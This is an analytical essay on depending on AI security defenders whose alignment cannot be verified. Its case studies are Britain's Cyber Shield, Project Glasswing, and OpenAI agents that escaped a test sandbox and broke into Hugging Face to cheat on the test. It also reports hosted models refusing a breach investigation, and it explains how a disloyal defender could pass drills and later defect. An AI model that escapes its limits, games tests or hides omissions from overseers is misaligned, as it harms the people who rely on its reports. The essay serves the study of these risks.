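# Depending on AI defenders whose own alignment cannot be verified

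## What it means to rely on AI defenders that cannot be verified

An AI defender is an AI system that people rely on to detect, stop or repair attacks, including attacks by other AI systems. The familiar examples are in cybersecurity, where these systems watch networks for intruders, search software for flaws and write patches. Outside cybersecurity, *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes placing a model inside a DNA-synthesis laboratory, where it would compare every requested sequence with a database of pathogen fragments and halt production if it found toxin genes.

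People turn to AI defenders because attacks by AI may be too fast and too numerous for people to answer alone. Sinkewicz (2026), in *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses*, reported that the security specialist Yagub Rahimov believes swarms of AI agents are turning cyberattacks into coordinated operations that human-led defenses may struggle to match, though he sees no need to panic. Bomey and Sabin (2026), in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*, found executives and researchers recommending more AI as the surest remedy. One executive compared restraining a powerful model to keeping a teenager in at night: a parent can forbid using the doors, the garage and the windows, but never think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall. Proponents hope that other AI systems will help people anticipate the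 methods they would otherwise miss.

No one can yet verify that an AI defender shares its owner's aims. Its developers may have trained it in much the same way as the system it has to stop, so if training went wrong in one, it may have gone wrong in both. Without the defender, the owner has to rely on people who respond too slowly to keep up with the attacks, but trusting it means giving control of security to a system whose alignment is unknown.

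### Alignment and hidden misalignment

Alignment concerns an AI system's motives. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* uses the usual definition, which is getting the system to do what its user wants. An aligned system may still not be capable enough to succeed. It may also do harm, since a system that runs a phishing campaign at a scammer's request is aligned with the scammer. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject.

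Some unwanted behavior is easy to see. In nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The institute noticed and published a report, and Anthropic followed with its own inquiry, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Hidden misalignment, which does not show in ordinary use or testing, is the more serious worry for anyone choosing a defender, since an owner who could see the problem would not deploy the system.

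Misalignment can arise because developers do not write a model's aims into it. They train the model by trial and error. It attempts a task, and the training process scores the attempt and adjusts the connections in the network. After enough rounds the model does well, but no one knows quite how. Because the scores depend only on behavior, two models with different aims can earn the same scores if they behave the same way in training.

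### Why good behavior is weak evidence of loyalty

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, describes an obstacle to inferring a model's motives from its behavior. He names it after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and looked unusually clean, but turned out to have run a sophisticated doping operation. If a change in training makes a model's deceptions disappear from the tests, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving or at judging when someone would notice.

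The other obstacle is that an AI system's behavior before it has power may not show how it would behave afterward. Karnofsky compares this to King Lear, who hands over his kingdom on the strength of two daughters' flattery and learns what they are like only once they hold power. He also cites Volkswagen's diesel engines, which ran their emissions controls only during laboratory tests and emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. An inspector can test a Volkswagen on the road, but the equivalent test of an AI system would mean giving it a real opportunity to overpower people and watching what it did.

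An AI defender whose aims its owner would reject has good reason to hide them at first. If it revealed them early, the owner would retrain it or switch it off, and it loses little by waiting. Its best policy is to serve well until it expects to gain more from defecting than from staying in service. Until then, it acts just as a loyal defender would. A major attack is a likely time for defection to become the better option, because the owner is then short of time and has no alternative defender.

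A clean record is evidence of a defender's loyalty only if a disloyal defender would be more likely to slip. Suppose the owner initially sees a 5 percent chance that the defender is disloyal. If a disloyal defender would slip once in a thousand ordinary tasks, and a loyal one never, a thousand clean tasks lower that chance to about 2 percent, and five thousand lower it to well below a tenth of a percent. If a disloyal defender would never slip on an ordinary task, the chance is still 5 percent after five million clean tasks. Good behavior is therefore evidence against disloyalty in a defender that is clumsy or cannot tell a test from real use.

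Models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Anthropic's researchers look for it in a model's internal activity as well as in what it writes. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company found this awareness shaped some concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. cheema objects that the company gave almost no estimate of which way the awareness pushed the model's behavior, or how far. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the internal representations of another model, Claude Sonnet 5, could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behavior so far.

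*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI cannot be measured directly, because nobody can safely put it where it could do serious harm and observe the result. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as honesty tests and probes of a model's internals, and then have to judge how well these proxies indicate alignment.

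In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the particular training these models had, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic judges that each of these grounds alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger conclusion if they are largely independent. Bowkis and colleagues distrust combining evidence this way because pieces of evidence that share assumptions and methods can be wrong together.

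This argument received little outside checking. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's document and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, and attributes the change to uncertainty after the recent incidents in cyber tests.

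### Four ways a defender can fail its owner

A loyal AI defender can still fail through incompetence. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* points out that a wrong autonomous action can isolate the wrong machine, break a production process or cause an outage.

Refusal differs in that the defender could help, but its developer's safeguards prevent it. Much defensive work looks like hacking, so rules against hacking also restrict defenders, as the AI platform Hugging Face discovered when it investigated a breach in July 2026. An opinion piece in CTech warned that organizations that do not test for such limits in advance may discover them only during an attack.

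In capture, an attacker takes control of a defender whose own aims were sound. One method is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the model will read. The danger predates current products. Many plans for aligning a powerful AI system use a helper, a second AI that scores or oversees it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates such plans by how much ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit the helper. It rates many as high risk and none as zero risk. Resistance to prompt injection has improved since. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

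That leaves defection, the subject here. A defender defects when, to serve its own aims, it withholds help or helps the attacker while its owner is relying on it.

These failures can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A missed alarm may be a mistake, the result of a planted instruction, or deliberate, and each calls for a different remedy. Realistic drills expose incompetence, because a merely incompetent system has no reason to perform better in a drill than in an attack. They also expose refusals, and conventional security work makes it harder for an attacker to capture the defender. But a disloyal defender would pass the drills, and making it more capable would only make its eventual defection more dangerous.

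### Why defection is worse than having no defender

To stop an intrusion, a defender needs permission to read logs, cut machines off from the network and change code. Those permissions are much of what an intruder spends weeks trying to get. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* proposes that permanent protection against a catastrophic AI requires an aligned AI with all the capabilities needed to cause the catastrophe, and that weak AI cannot guard against strong AI. The essay adds that formally verified software, in which a mathematical proof rules out whole categories of flaw, may be an exception because building it takes very different abilities from hacking.

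An AI defender also has a record of which alarms exist, which ones the staff ignore and where the backups are. The owner relies on it to learn what is happening on the network, so a disloyal defender can report that all is well when it isn't. A company without a defender at least knows that no one is watching its network.

Relying on an AI defender can also leave a company with fewer alternatives. The company may stop hiring analysts, and the analysts it keeps may lose practice. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the extreme case on the podcast AXRP (2021), a society that has delegated its work to a hundred billion AI workers. One problem then is that "you don't have any other options", and the other is that the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. A security team that has shrunk to three people and a model is in a similar position on a much smaller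 scale.

An AI defender can be worth having even if its loyalty cannot be verified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a company has a 30 percent chance of succeeding if the company has no AI defender, 5 percent if it has a loyal one and 90 percent if it has a disloyal one. Then the defender is worth having unless the chance that it is disloyal exceeds about 29 percent. Now suppose that a successful attack does ten times as much damage when the defender is disloyal, because the company has no fallback and other companies' defenders are failing in the same week. The threshold drops to about 3 percent. Even an owner who is confident that disloyalty is rare therefore has to consider how many defenders would fail at the same time.

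### Training lineage and correlated failure

That depends on what the defenders have in common. Developers usually start with a base model, a large network already trained on a vast body of text, and train it further for a particular job. A model's training lineage is the base model, data, methods and earlier models used to produce it.

A security firm might build its defender on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and a criminal group might build an attacking agent on the same model. If the base model has a hidden aim or a tendency to side with systems like itself, both the defender and the attacker it faces may inherit it, unless later training happens to remove it.

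A milder version of this arrangement already exists. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. To look for more, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. People probably could not have done this review, since at a minute per transcript it would take one person more than 75 years of full-time work. Nothing suggests that the review went wrong, but a blind spot common to Claude models would have affected the model doing the review as well as the models being reviewed.

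Correlated failure is the tendency of several systems to fail together because they share a cause of failure. It makes a second defender less useful as a backup. If two defenders each fail one time in a hundred, independently, both fail together one time in 10,000. If half of each one's failures come from a shared cause, both fail together about one time in 200, fifty times as often. The same applies to layered safety techniques. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), several protections with identical failure modes would be no better than one.

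Scale makes this worse. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even near-perfect alignment may not be enough, since a tiny failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses, and a system that can copy itself can spread a single deviation widely. Shared lineage can also help, because if the base model is sound, all its descendants are more likely to be sound, so carefully inspecting one model is useful for many. But much then depends on a single judgment about the base model. Experiments on related models have begun to measure how strongly their failures coincide.

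### Three levels of delegation

The harm an AI defender can do by defecting also depends on how much control the owner has given it. One example is a hospital whose network an intruder enters at three in the morning.

At the lowest level, the defender only advises. It might tell the technician on duty that a server is behaving oddly, and the technician decides what to do. A disloyal defender can do harm only through what it reports and what it leaves out, but it can still do a lot, because the technician won't know to investigate a problem it doesn't report.

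When the defender acts with human approval, it proposes to disconnect the server and waits for the technician to agree. The technician's understanding limits how safe this is. The technician can think about each proposal when there are ten a night, but at ten a minute must either slow the defender down or approve proposals without thinking about them.

A defender that acts alone disconnects the server and reports afterwards. Only this arrangement gives the owner the full speed that justified having an AI defender, but it is also the only one in which the defender can shut down the wrong ward's systems, or let the intruder through, before anyone can object.

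The speed of attacks is a reason for owners to let AI defenders act alone, but doubts about the defenders' loyalty are a reason not to. How much autonomy owners should allow depends on whether defenders with a common lineage would fail together, whether an audit can find disloyalty before it causes harm, how much is lost by distrusting a loyal defender, and which defenses work without anyone having to trust the system that produced them.

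## Britain's Cyber Shield and Project Glasswing

Cyber Shield, a British government project from 2026, would put AI agents into the country's most important networks to find and repair weaknesses, sometimes with no human involved. In Project Glasswing, also from 2026, Anthropic has given selected organizations a model that finds flaws in critical software, though people still do much of the fixing. Neither the British government nor Glasswing's members can verify the aims of the models they use.

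### What Cyber Shield's agents would do

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is developing Cyber Shield with the government's science and technology department. Officials first mentioned the idea in April 2026, and the NCSC set out its plan in July. Security teams already use a red team to attack their own organization and find weaknesses, and a blue team to defend against those attacks. Cyber Shield would use AI agents in the same two roles, with red agents probing networks while blue agents defend them in real time. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the organizations that own the networks would control both kinds of agent.

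Some of the agents' work would only gather information. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists six functions that the NCSC considers necessary, including scanning important ranges of British internet addresses to see how exposed the country is. Other functions would change live systems. The agents would make "significant real-time changes" to the networks they protect, and automated workflows would block known malicious domains nationwide. People would set the limits in advance, but the agents would not necessarily need approval for each action.

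The NCSC plans to start with agents that advise and later move to agents that act alone. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes agents that would first identify vulnerabilities and threats and only later move to automated repair. In May, The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026) described an even more modest role, in which agents would "detect and flag" threats. Futurescot, a Scottish technology publication, notes that some of the six functions need further research.

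GCHQ hopes to have the system running within five years, by about 2031. It would cover energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The NCSC's later announcement, *Cyber chief*, warns in its headline of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. If both estimates are right, British utilities could face such attacks for two or three years before the shield is ready, and their managers will be tempted to let agents act alone before the research is finished.

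Each organization's agents would also share what they learned, so lessons from an attack on one water company could help protect the others. But the same connections could spread false reports or false assurances that all is well. The risk is greater if the agents share a training lineage. The NCSC has invited the leading AI developers to take part, and Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, wrote that government cannot build or run the shield alone. If most of the agents ran on one or two companies' models, a red agent might overlook the same things as the blue agent it was testing.

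Security specialists who spoke to Computer Weekly welcomed the plan but doubted that the government could deliver it. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio said that old equipment and slow patching would keep most of the relevant organizations from defending themselves at machine speed. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked whether anyone would act on the findings of a large automated scanner. Haigh himself had written of "significant delivery challenges". None of the four specialists quoted raised the possibility that an agent might work as designed for years and then side with an attacker.

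One of them, Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, argued that the organizations being breached today mostly fail at basics such as strong passwords and correct configuration, rather than falling to the sophisticated AI attacks the shield is meant to counter. But AI attackers can also use simple methods. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer, in most cases by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials. Better passwords would therefore also help against some AI attackers, without requiring anyone to trust an AI defender.

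### What the NCSC advises other organizations

While it plans the shield, the NCSC has been advising other organizations to limit what they let AI agents do. In May 2026 it joined five agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand in writing the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. A blue agent that makes real-time changes at a power company would be doing a high-risk task on a critical system. Taken literally, the advice rules out the finished version of Cyber Shield, at least for now.

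The agencies also discuss deception, which is unusual in practical security advice. They write that agents may behave differently under evaluation, and that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception. An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, or conceal vulnerabilities it discovers. A red agent that concealed vulnerabilities would be defecting, and this would be very hard to notice because the only symptom would be a missing report. In a less sinister example, an agent told to maximize a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a reboot. The agencies also warn that outsiders may take over an agent and use its access as an insider would.

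Several of the recommended precautions would work whatever the agent's aims were. The agencies recommend that a human approve high-stakes actions and that operators prevent agents from changing their own permissions or writing to the logs of their actions. A disloyal agent that cannot edit the logs leaves evidence, but someone has to read them to find it. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies recommend approval by several agents. This protects well against random errors, but much less well if the agents share a base model and have inherited the same hidden aim.

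The agencies also recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in stages, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce its role. This is sensible for software that makes mistakes, since the mistakes will probably show up while the stakes are still low. It offers little protection against a defender that is waiting for a better opportunity to do harm, because such a defender would pass every stage and gain more access that it could later misuse.

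On August 20 the NCSC added its own interim advice, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorized actions. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The NCSC advises organizations to first work out how much autonomy an agent needs, and not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards, which can fail or prove insufficient where the risks are high.

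The August advice does not forbid autonomy. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes three arrangements that the NCSC distinguishes: a person approves each action first, a person watches and can intervene, or no person reviews the agent's work. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight, with named people responsible for the agent, and technical controls that do not depend on the agent's cooperation. It also recommends running every agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts which files, machines and networks the agent can reach. In the strictest version, the agent has no external network access and the model runs on local hardware.

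These precautions suit an office assistant better than an AI defender. A blue agent that shares warnings with other organizations needs a network connection. The NCSC also warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in their own sandboxes, and security agents are built to find weaknesses. A hospital most needs an autonomous defender at night, when few people are there to watch it, but the NCSC suggests that organizations first run experiments during office hours, when more people are present, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

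The NCSC wants operators to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately by cutting it off from the network and from the model that runs it. If the agent is holding off an intruder, its owner may lose that defense during the attack unless staff can take over, whereas stopping an agent that sorts invoices only leaves some work unfinished. An owner without a fallback might hesitate to shut down a defensive agent even with good reason to.

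### Chismon's case against relying on agents now

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made the agency's most direct argument for caution in a September 2026 post on its website, *One does not simply defend agentically*. He began with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical while "all defensive problems are political problems".

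An attacker's software can usually detect whether an exploit worked, so it can automatically try thousands of approaches and keep the ones that succeed. Defenders often lack this feedback. If nobody breaks in this month, the new firewall rule may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack.

Mistakes can also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker may lose nothing when an attack fails, but a defender works on the live systems it is supposed to protect. Chismon's examples, as Martin recounts them, were a patch that cuts off staff's remote access to the network and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack that stops a company's computers and a botched defense that does the same, except that they "can't shout at an attacker over the phone". He concluded that a person has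 to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

Chismon accepts that this puts defenders at a disadvantage. If attackers can let AI run freely and defenders cannot, AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defenses struggle to keep up. He calls this "an inconvenient truth". In the meantime, he thinks organizations should keep improving their security by traditional means, and he warns them not to wait for AI agents to protect them.

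The NCSC suggests that organizations decide what to automate by judging each action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By these criteria, blocking a known malicious domain is a fairly good candidate. The block may affect the whole country, but its effects are easy to foresee and an operator can lift it quickly. Rewriting the software that controls a water pump is a poor candidate, since an error could interrupt the water supply before anyone could undo it.

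Chismon's argument would apply to a perfectly aligned agent that sometimes made mistakes, so it gives owners a reason for caution even if they think hidden misalignment is far-fetched. Some of the ratings change, however, if the agent might be disloyal. An agent that has been waiting for a crisis is less predictable than its past conduct suggests. Reversibility is less affected, because an operator who can undo an action can do so whatever the agent's motive was.

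Chismon gives summarizing threat intelligence for human analysts as an example of a low-risk use of AI. The risk is low if the AI only makes mistakes, since an analyst will spot many of them and the summary changes nothing on the network. But a disloyal AI could leave out a crucial warning. Analysts could guard against this by reading a random sample of the original reports, though this would use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

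The post and the plan for Cyber Shield are compatible if they refer to different years. Chismon, a specialist at the NCSC, says that making autonomous defense safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem, and the agency intends to publish a research agenda on it as part of the project. The agency's annual review, in *Cyber Shield* (2026), still describes the program as building "agentic detection, analysis and response". In effect, the NCSC is counting on researchers to solve the safety problem within five years.

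### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is further along and gives the AI a narrower job. On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced that an unreleased general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wanted to secure critical software before attackers could use similar models against it. It named eleven partners: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. About 50 organizations had access at first, and on June 2 Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more would join.

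By May 22 the participants had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). According to Anthropic's May update, the model estimated that it had found 23,019 vulnerabilities in open-source software, and it rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic wrote that finding flaws had become far easier, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify and report them, and design and deploy patches. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it while withholding the details. He also rejected the widespread belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding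 flaws. By Martin's account, software makers issued patches at record rates over the following months, but that does not establish how many of Glasswing's discoveries they had fixed.

The delay matters because if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too. The delay also creates pressure to delegate more to AI. If an engineer needed one day to check and repair each open-source vulnerability on the May list, 100 engineers would need 230 working days, or about a year, to finish it. Letting AI write the patches would be the obvious way to speed up the work, but whether an owner could trust those patches would depend on how well people could test them.

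As long as the model only reports flaws, its partners can check much of its work without trusting it. An engineer can try to reproduce a reported fault, and a false report does little harm beyond wasting some time. But the partners can't tell from the reports what the model left out. If it had found 23,039 vulnerabilities and withheld 20, its report would look the same as a complete one. A partner could have people or an unrelated model search the same code. If they found a serious flaw that the first model hadn't reported, that would show the report was incomplete, but not whether the omission was deliberate.

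Glasswing also concentrates reliance on one model. Its partners make operating systems, browsers, cloud services and chips, and the security companies among them protect many other organizations. If they all replaced their older methods with Mythos Preview, a single blind spot could leave the same kind of flaw in most of the world's important software. Using it alongside those methods would probably make them safer than before, even if the model's alignment were in doubt.

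### Anthropic's assurances about its own models

Glasswing's partners can judge for themselves how well the model finds flaws, but they depend largely on Anthropic to judge its aims, because a customer who can only give the model tasks cannot inspect its training or internal activity. They have the verbal estimate in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown is "very unlikely".

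A partner deciding how far to rely on such a model would need to know what probability "very unlikely" means. Suppose a company would be better off with an AI defender only if the chance of disloyalty were below 3 percent. It should accept a defender with a 1 percent chance and refuse one with a 5 percent chance, but someone might call either chance very unlikely. The word "pervasive" is also ambiguous. A model that defected only in a rare kind of crisis might not count as pervasively misaligned, though that is exactly the kind of model a defender's owner should fear.

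Mythos 5's conduct in the hacking exercise has not made this judgment easier, nor has how often awareness of being tested shaped Mythos 5.2's choices. The company deserves credit for publishing findings that count against its products. But it sells those products, and outsiders have checked its August argument only lightly.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department decided it should not rely on Anthropic's models at all and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. The dispute began over the terms of use, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic, which had signed a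 $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes. The case is therefore closer to the problem of a defender that refuses than one that defects. Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. It sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in California found one of them unlawful, saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation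 by two votes to one, finding that the department had enough grounds to treat Claude's continued use in its systems as a national-security risk. That ruling supports restrictions on the use of Claude by the military and by contractors doing Pentagon work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

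## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it discovered that autonomous AI agents had broken into its production systems, and it used AI defenders to find out what the agents had done. OpenAI later announced that the agents were its own models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards off when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them cheat on the test.

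### How Hugging Face used AI to respond

Hugging Face runs its security records through an AI defender, a language model that separates real warnings from routine noise. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system flagged the intrusion by connecting several of these warnings.

People were slower to react. The first alerts came on Saturday, July 11, according to 鲍's *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, which draws on an article by Thomas Wolf, one of Hugging Face's founders. The training site TryHackMe reports that the system did not page the on-call team, which delayed the response. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on Monday and has since arranged for serious alerts to page someone within minutes on any day of the week. It could also have let the triage system cut off intruders by itself. Paging a person is slower but requires less trust in the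 system.

The team then had to learn what the intruders had reached, so that it would know which credentials to revoke and which machines to rebuild. The attack log contained more than 17,000 actions, most of which had failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). At a minute per action, ten people would need about three and a half working days to read it. Hugging Face gave the log to AI agents, which reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It concluded that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and it found no sign of tampering with its public models.

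The attack was a fairly lenient test of these defenses. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said that whenever the intruders issued a destructive command to the company's cloud services, they used a setting that only simulates the result. Most of the intruders had also stopped before the company locked them out. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended them. An intruder intent on destruction could have done far more harm between Saturday's alerts and Monday.

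### Refusal by the hosted models

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with hosted models, which run on their developers' computers. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, which the developers' safeguards blocked. Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but Forlini reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused "a large part of that work". According to Wolf, the team was using a commercial security tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

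The safeguards were working as Anthropic had designed them. Anthropic screens requests for potentially harmful hacking tasks using smaller AI systems called classifiers. The Stack quotes the company's statement of June 30, two weeks before the refusals, that it had deliberately set these classifiers to block some requests it knew were likely benign. A classifier that has only the text of a request can't easily determine whether someone submitting attack code is investigating a break-in or planning one, and an attacker can always claim to be an investigator. Stricter settings stop more attackers but also block more legitimate users. A refusal is a nuisance for most of those users, but it was more serious for Hugging Face because it was responding to a break-in.

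Nothing suggests that the models refused in order to serve aims of their own, so this was not defection, but it still left Hugging Face without the help it had counted on. Refusal is less dangerous than disloyalty if the owner has a substitute ready. Hugging Face knew that it had been refused and could look for another model. A disloyal model might have accepted the log and produced a convincing report that omitted one stolen credential. Hugging Face would not have known to revoke it, and the intruder could have used it to return.

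Some commentators used the episode to argue against restricting American models. The investor David Sacks saw no reason to limit them on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face, however, said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

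The value of the safeguards depends partly on what attackers can get elsewhere. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July, Hugging Face's own platform hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their guardrails removed. In the same article, George Kurtz, who heads the security company CrowdStrike, said that open-weight models were becoming almost as good as the leading ones. While the leading models remain better, their refusals keep the strongest tools from some attackers. As the gap closes, those refusals protect less but hinder defenders just as much.

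A developer can also vet customers in advance, so that it relies less on judging each request. After the breach, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber program and helped the company use OpenAI's models for defense (OpenAI, 2026). An organization that waits until an attack to apply for such a program may get access too late, and the developer still decides who gets in. Approval also meant that Hugging Face would be using AI defenders from the company whose models had just attacked it.

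### GLM-5.2 as the substitute

Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, running on its own machines. Tom's Hardware reports that the model is free to download, that its developer is on the US trade blacklist, and that it led one index of openly available models. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) also names GLM-5.2, but according to 鲍, Wolf wrote that the team used a version extended by the chipmaker Nvidia, which let the team set its own guardrails. If so, the defender's aims depended on training by two companies, and Hugging Face would have had to trust both.

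Running the model locally kept the attackers' data, including the credentials in it, on Hugging Face's systems. It also meant that no outside developer could block the work halfway through or withdraw the model. Hugging Face now advises other organizations to vet, before an incident, a capable model that they can run themselves.

That advice doesn't establish whether the model is loyal. Vetting can show that a model is able and willing to read attack logs, but any hidden aim would also be in the downloaded copy. Cutting the machine off from the network can stop a disloyal model from sending secrets out, but not from omitting something from its report.

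Engineers could check what GLM-5.2 reported more easily than what it left out, as with the vulnerability reports in Project Glasswing. Most victims of a break-in never get to compare their defender's account with the attacker's own records. Hugging Face later had that advantage, because OpenAI held records of the attackers' side of the incident and contributed to the technical report.

### Choosing a defender without knowing the attacker

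When Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, it did not know which model was attacking it. On July 16 it wrote that the intruders might be running on a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or on an unrestricted open-weight model. It had already reported the breach to law enforcement but could not name a culprit, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

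For a week after the lockout, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose models were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that on July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that had turned up in OpenAI's own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realized only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

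Hugging Face therefore could not be sure that its defender was unrelated to the attacker. A criminal group using the best free model it could find might well have chosen GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face would then have been investigating the attack with a copy of the model that carried it out. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 percent of the actual attackers were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month. A victim that turned to OpenAI's newest product for help could have given the evidence to one of the models that had broken in.

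An owner can reduce this risk by preparing two defenders from different developers and comparing their reports, since an attacking model is less likely to share a training lineage with both. The second defender is worth the expense only if related models tend to fail in the same ways, which researchers have begun to test.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

News reports said that OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he said that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it", and that it had found its way out of the task by cheating. But Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, which evaluates AI models' hacking abilities, said in *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) that the models understood that OpenAI did not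 want them to escape and hack another company, and did so anyway.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, took a middle position. He thought "rogue" was right if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals. If the word means that an AI system acted outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend, the agents were rogue whatever their motives were.

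All three men spoke in July, before OpenAI and the outside investigators published excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. The excerpts support Ladish's account of what the agents knew. One agent wrote that the user had authorized only the target server. Another wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but that it should continue because "peers" were doing it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the behavior misaligned.

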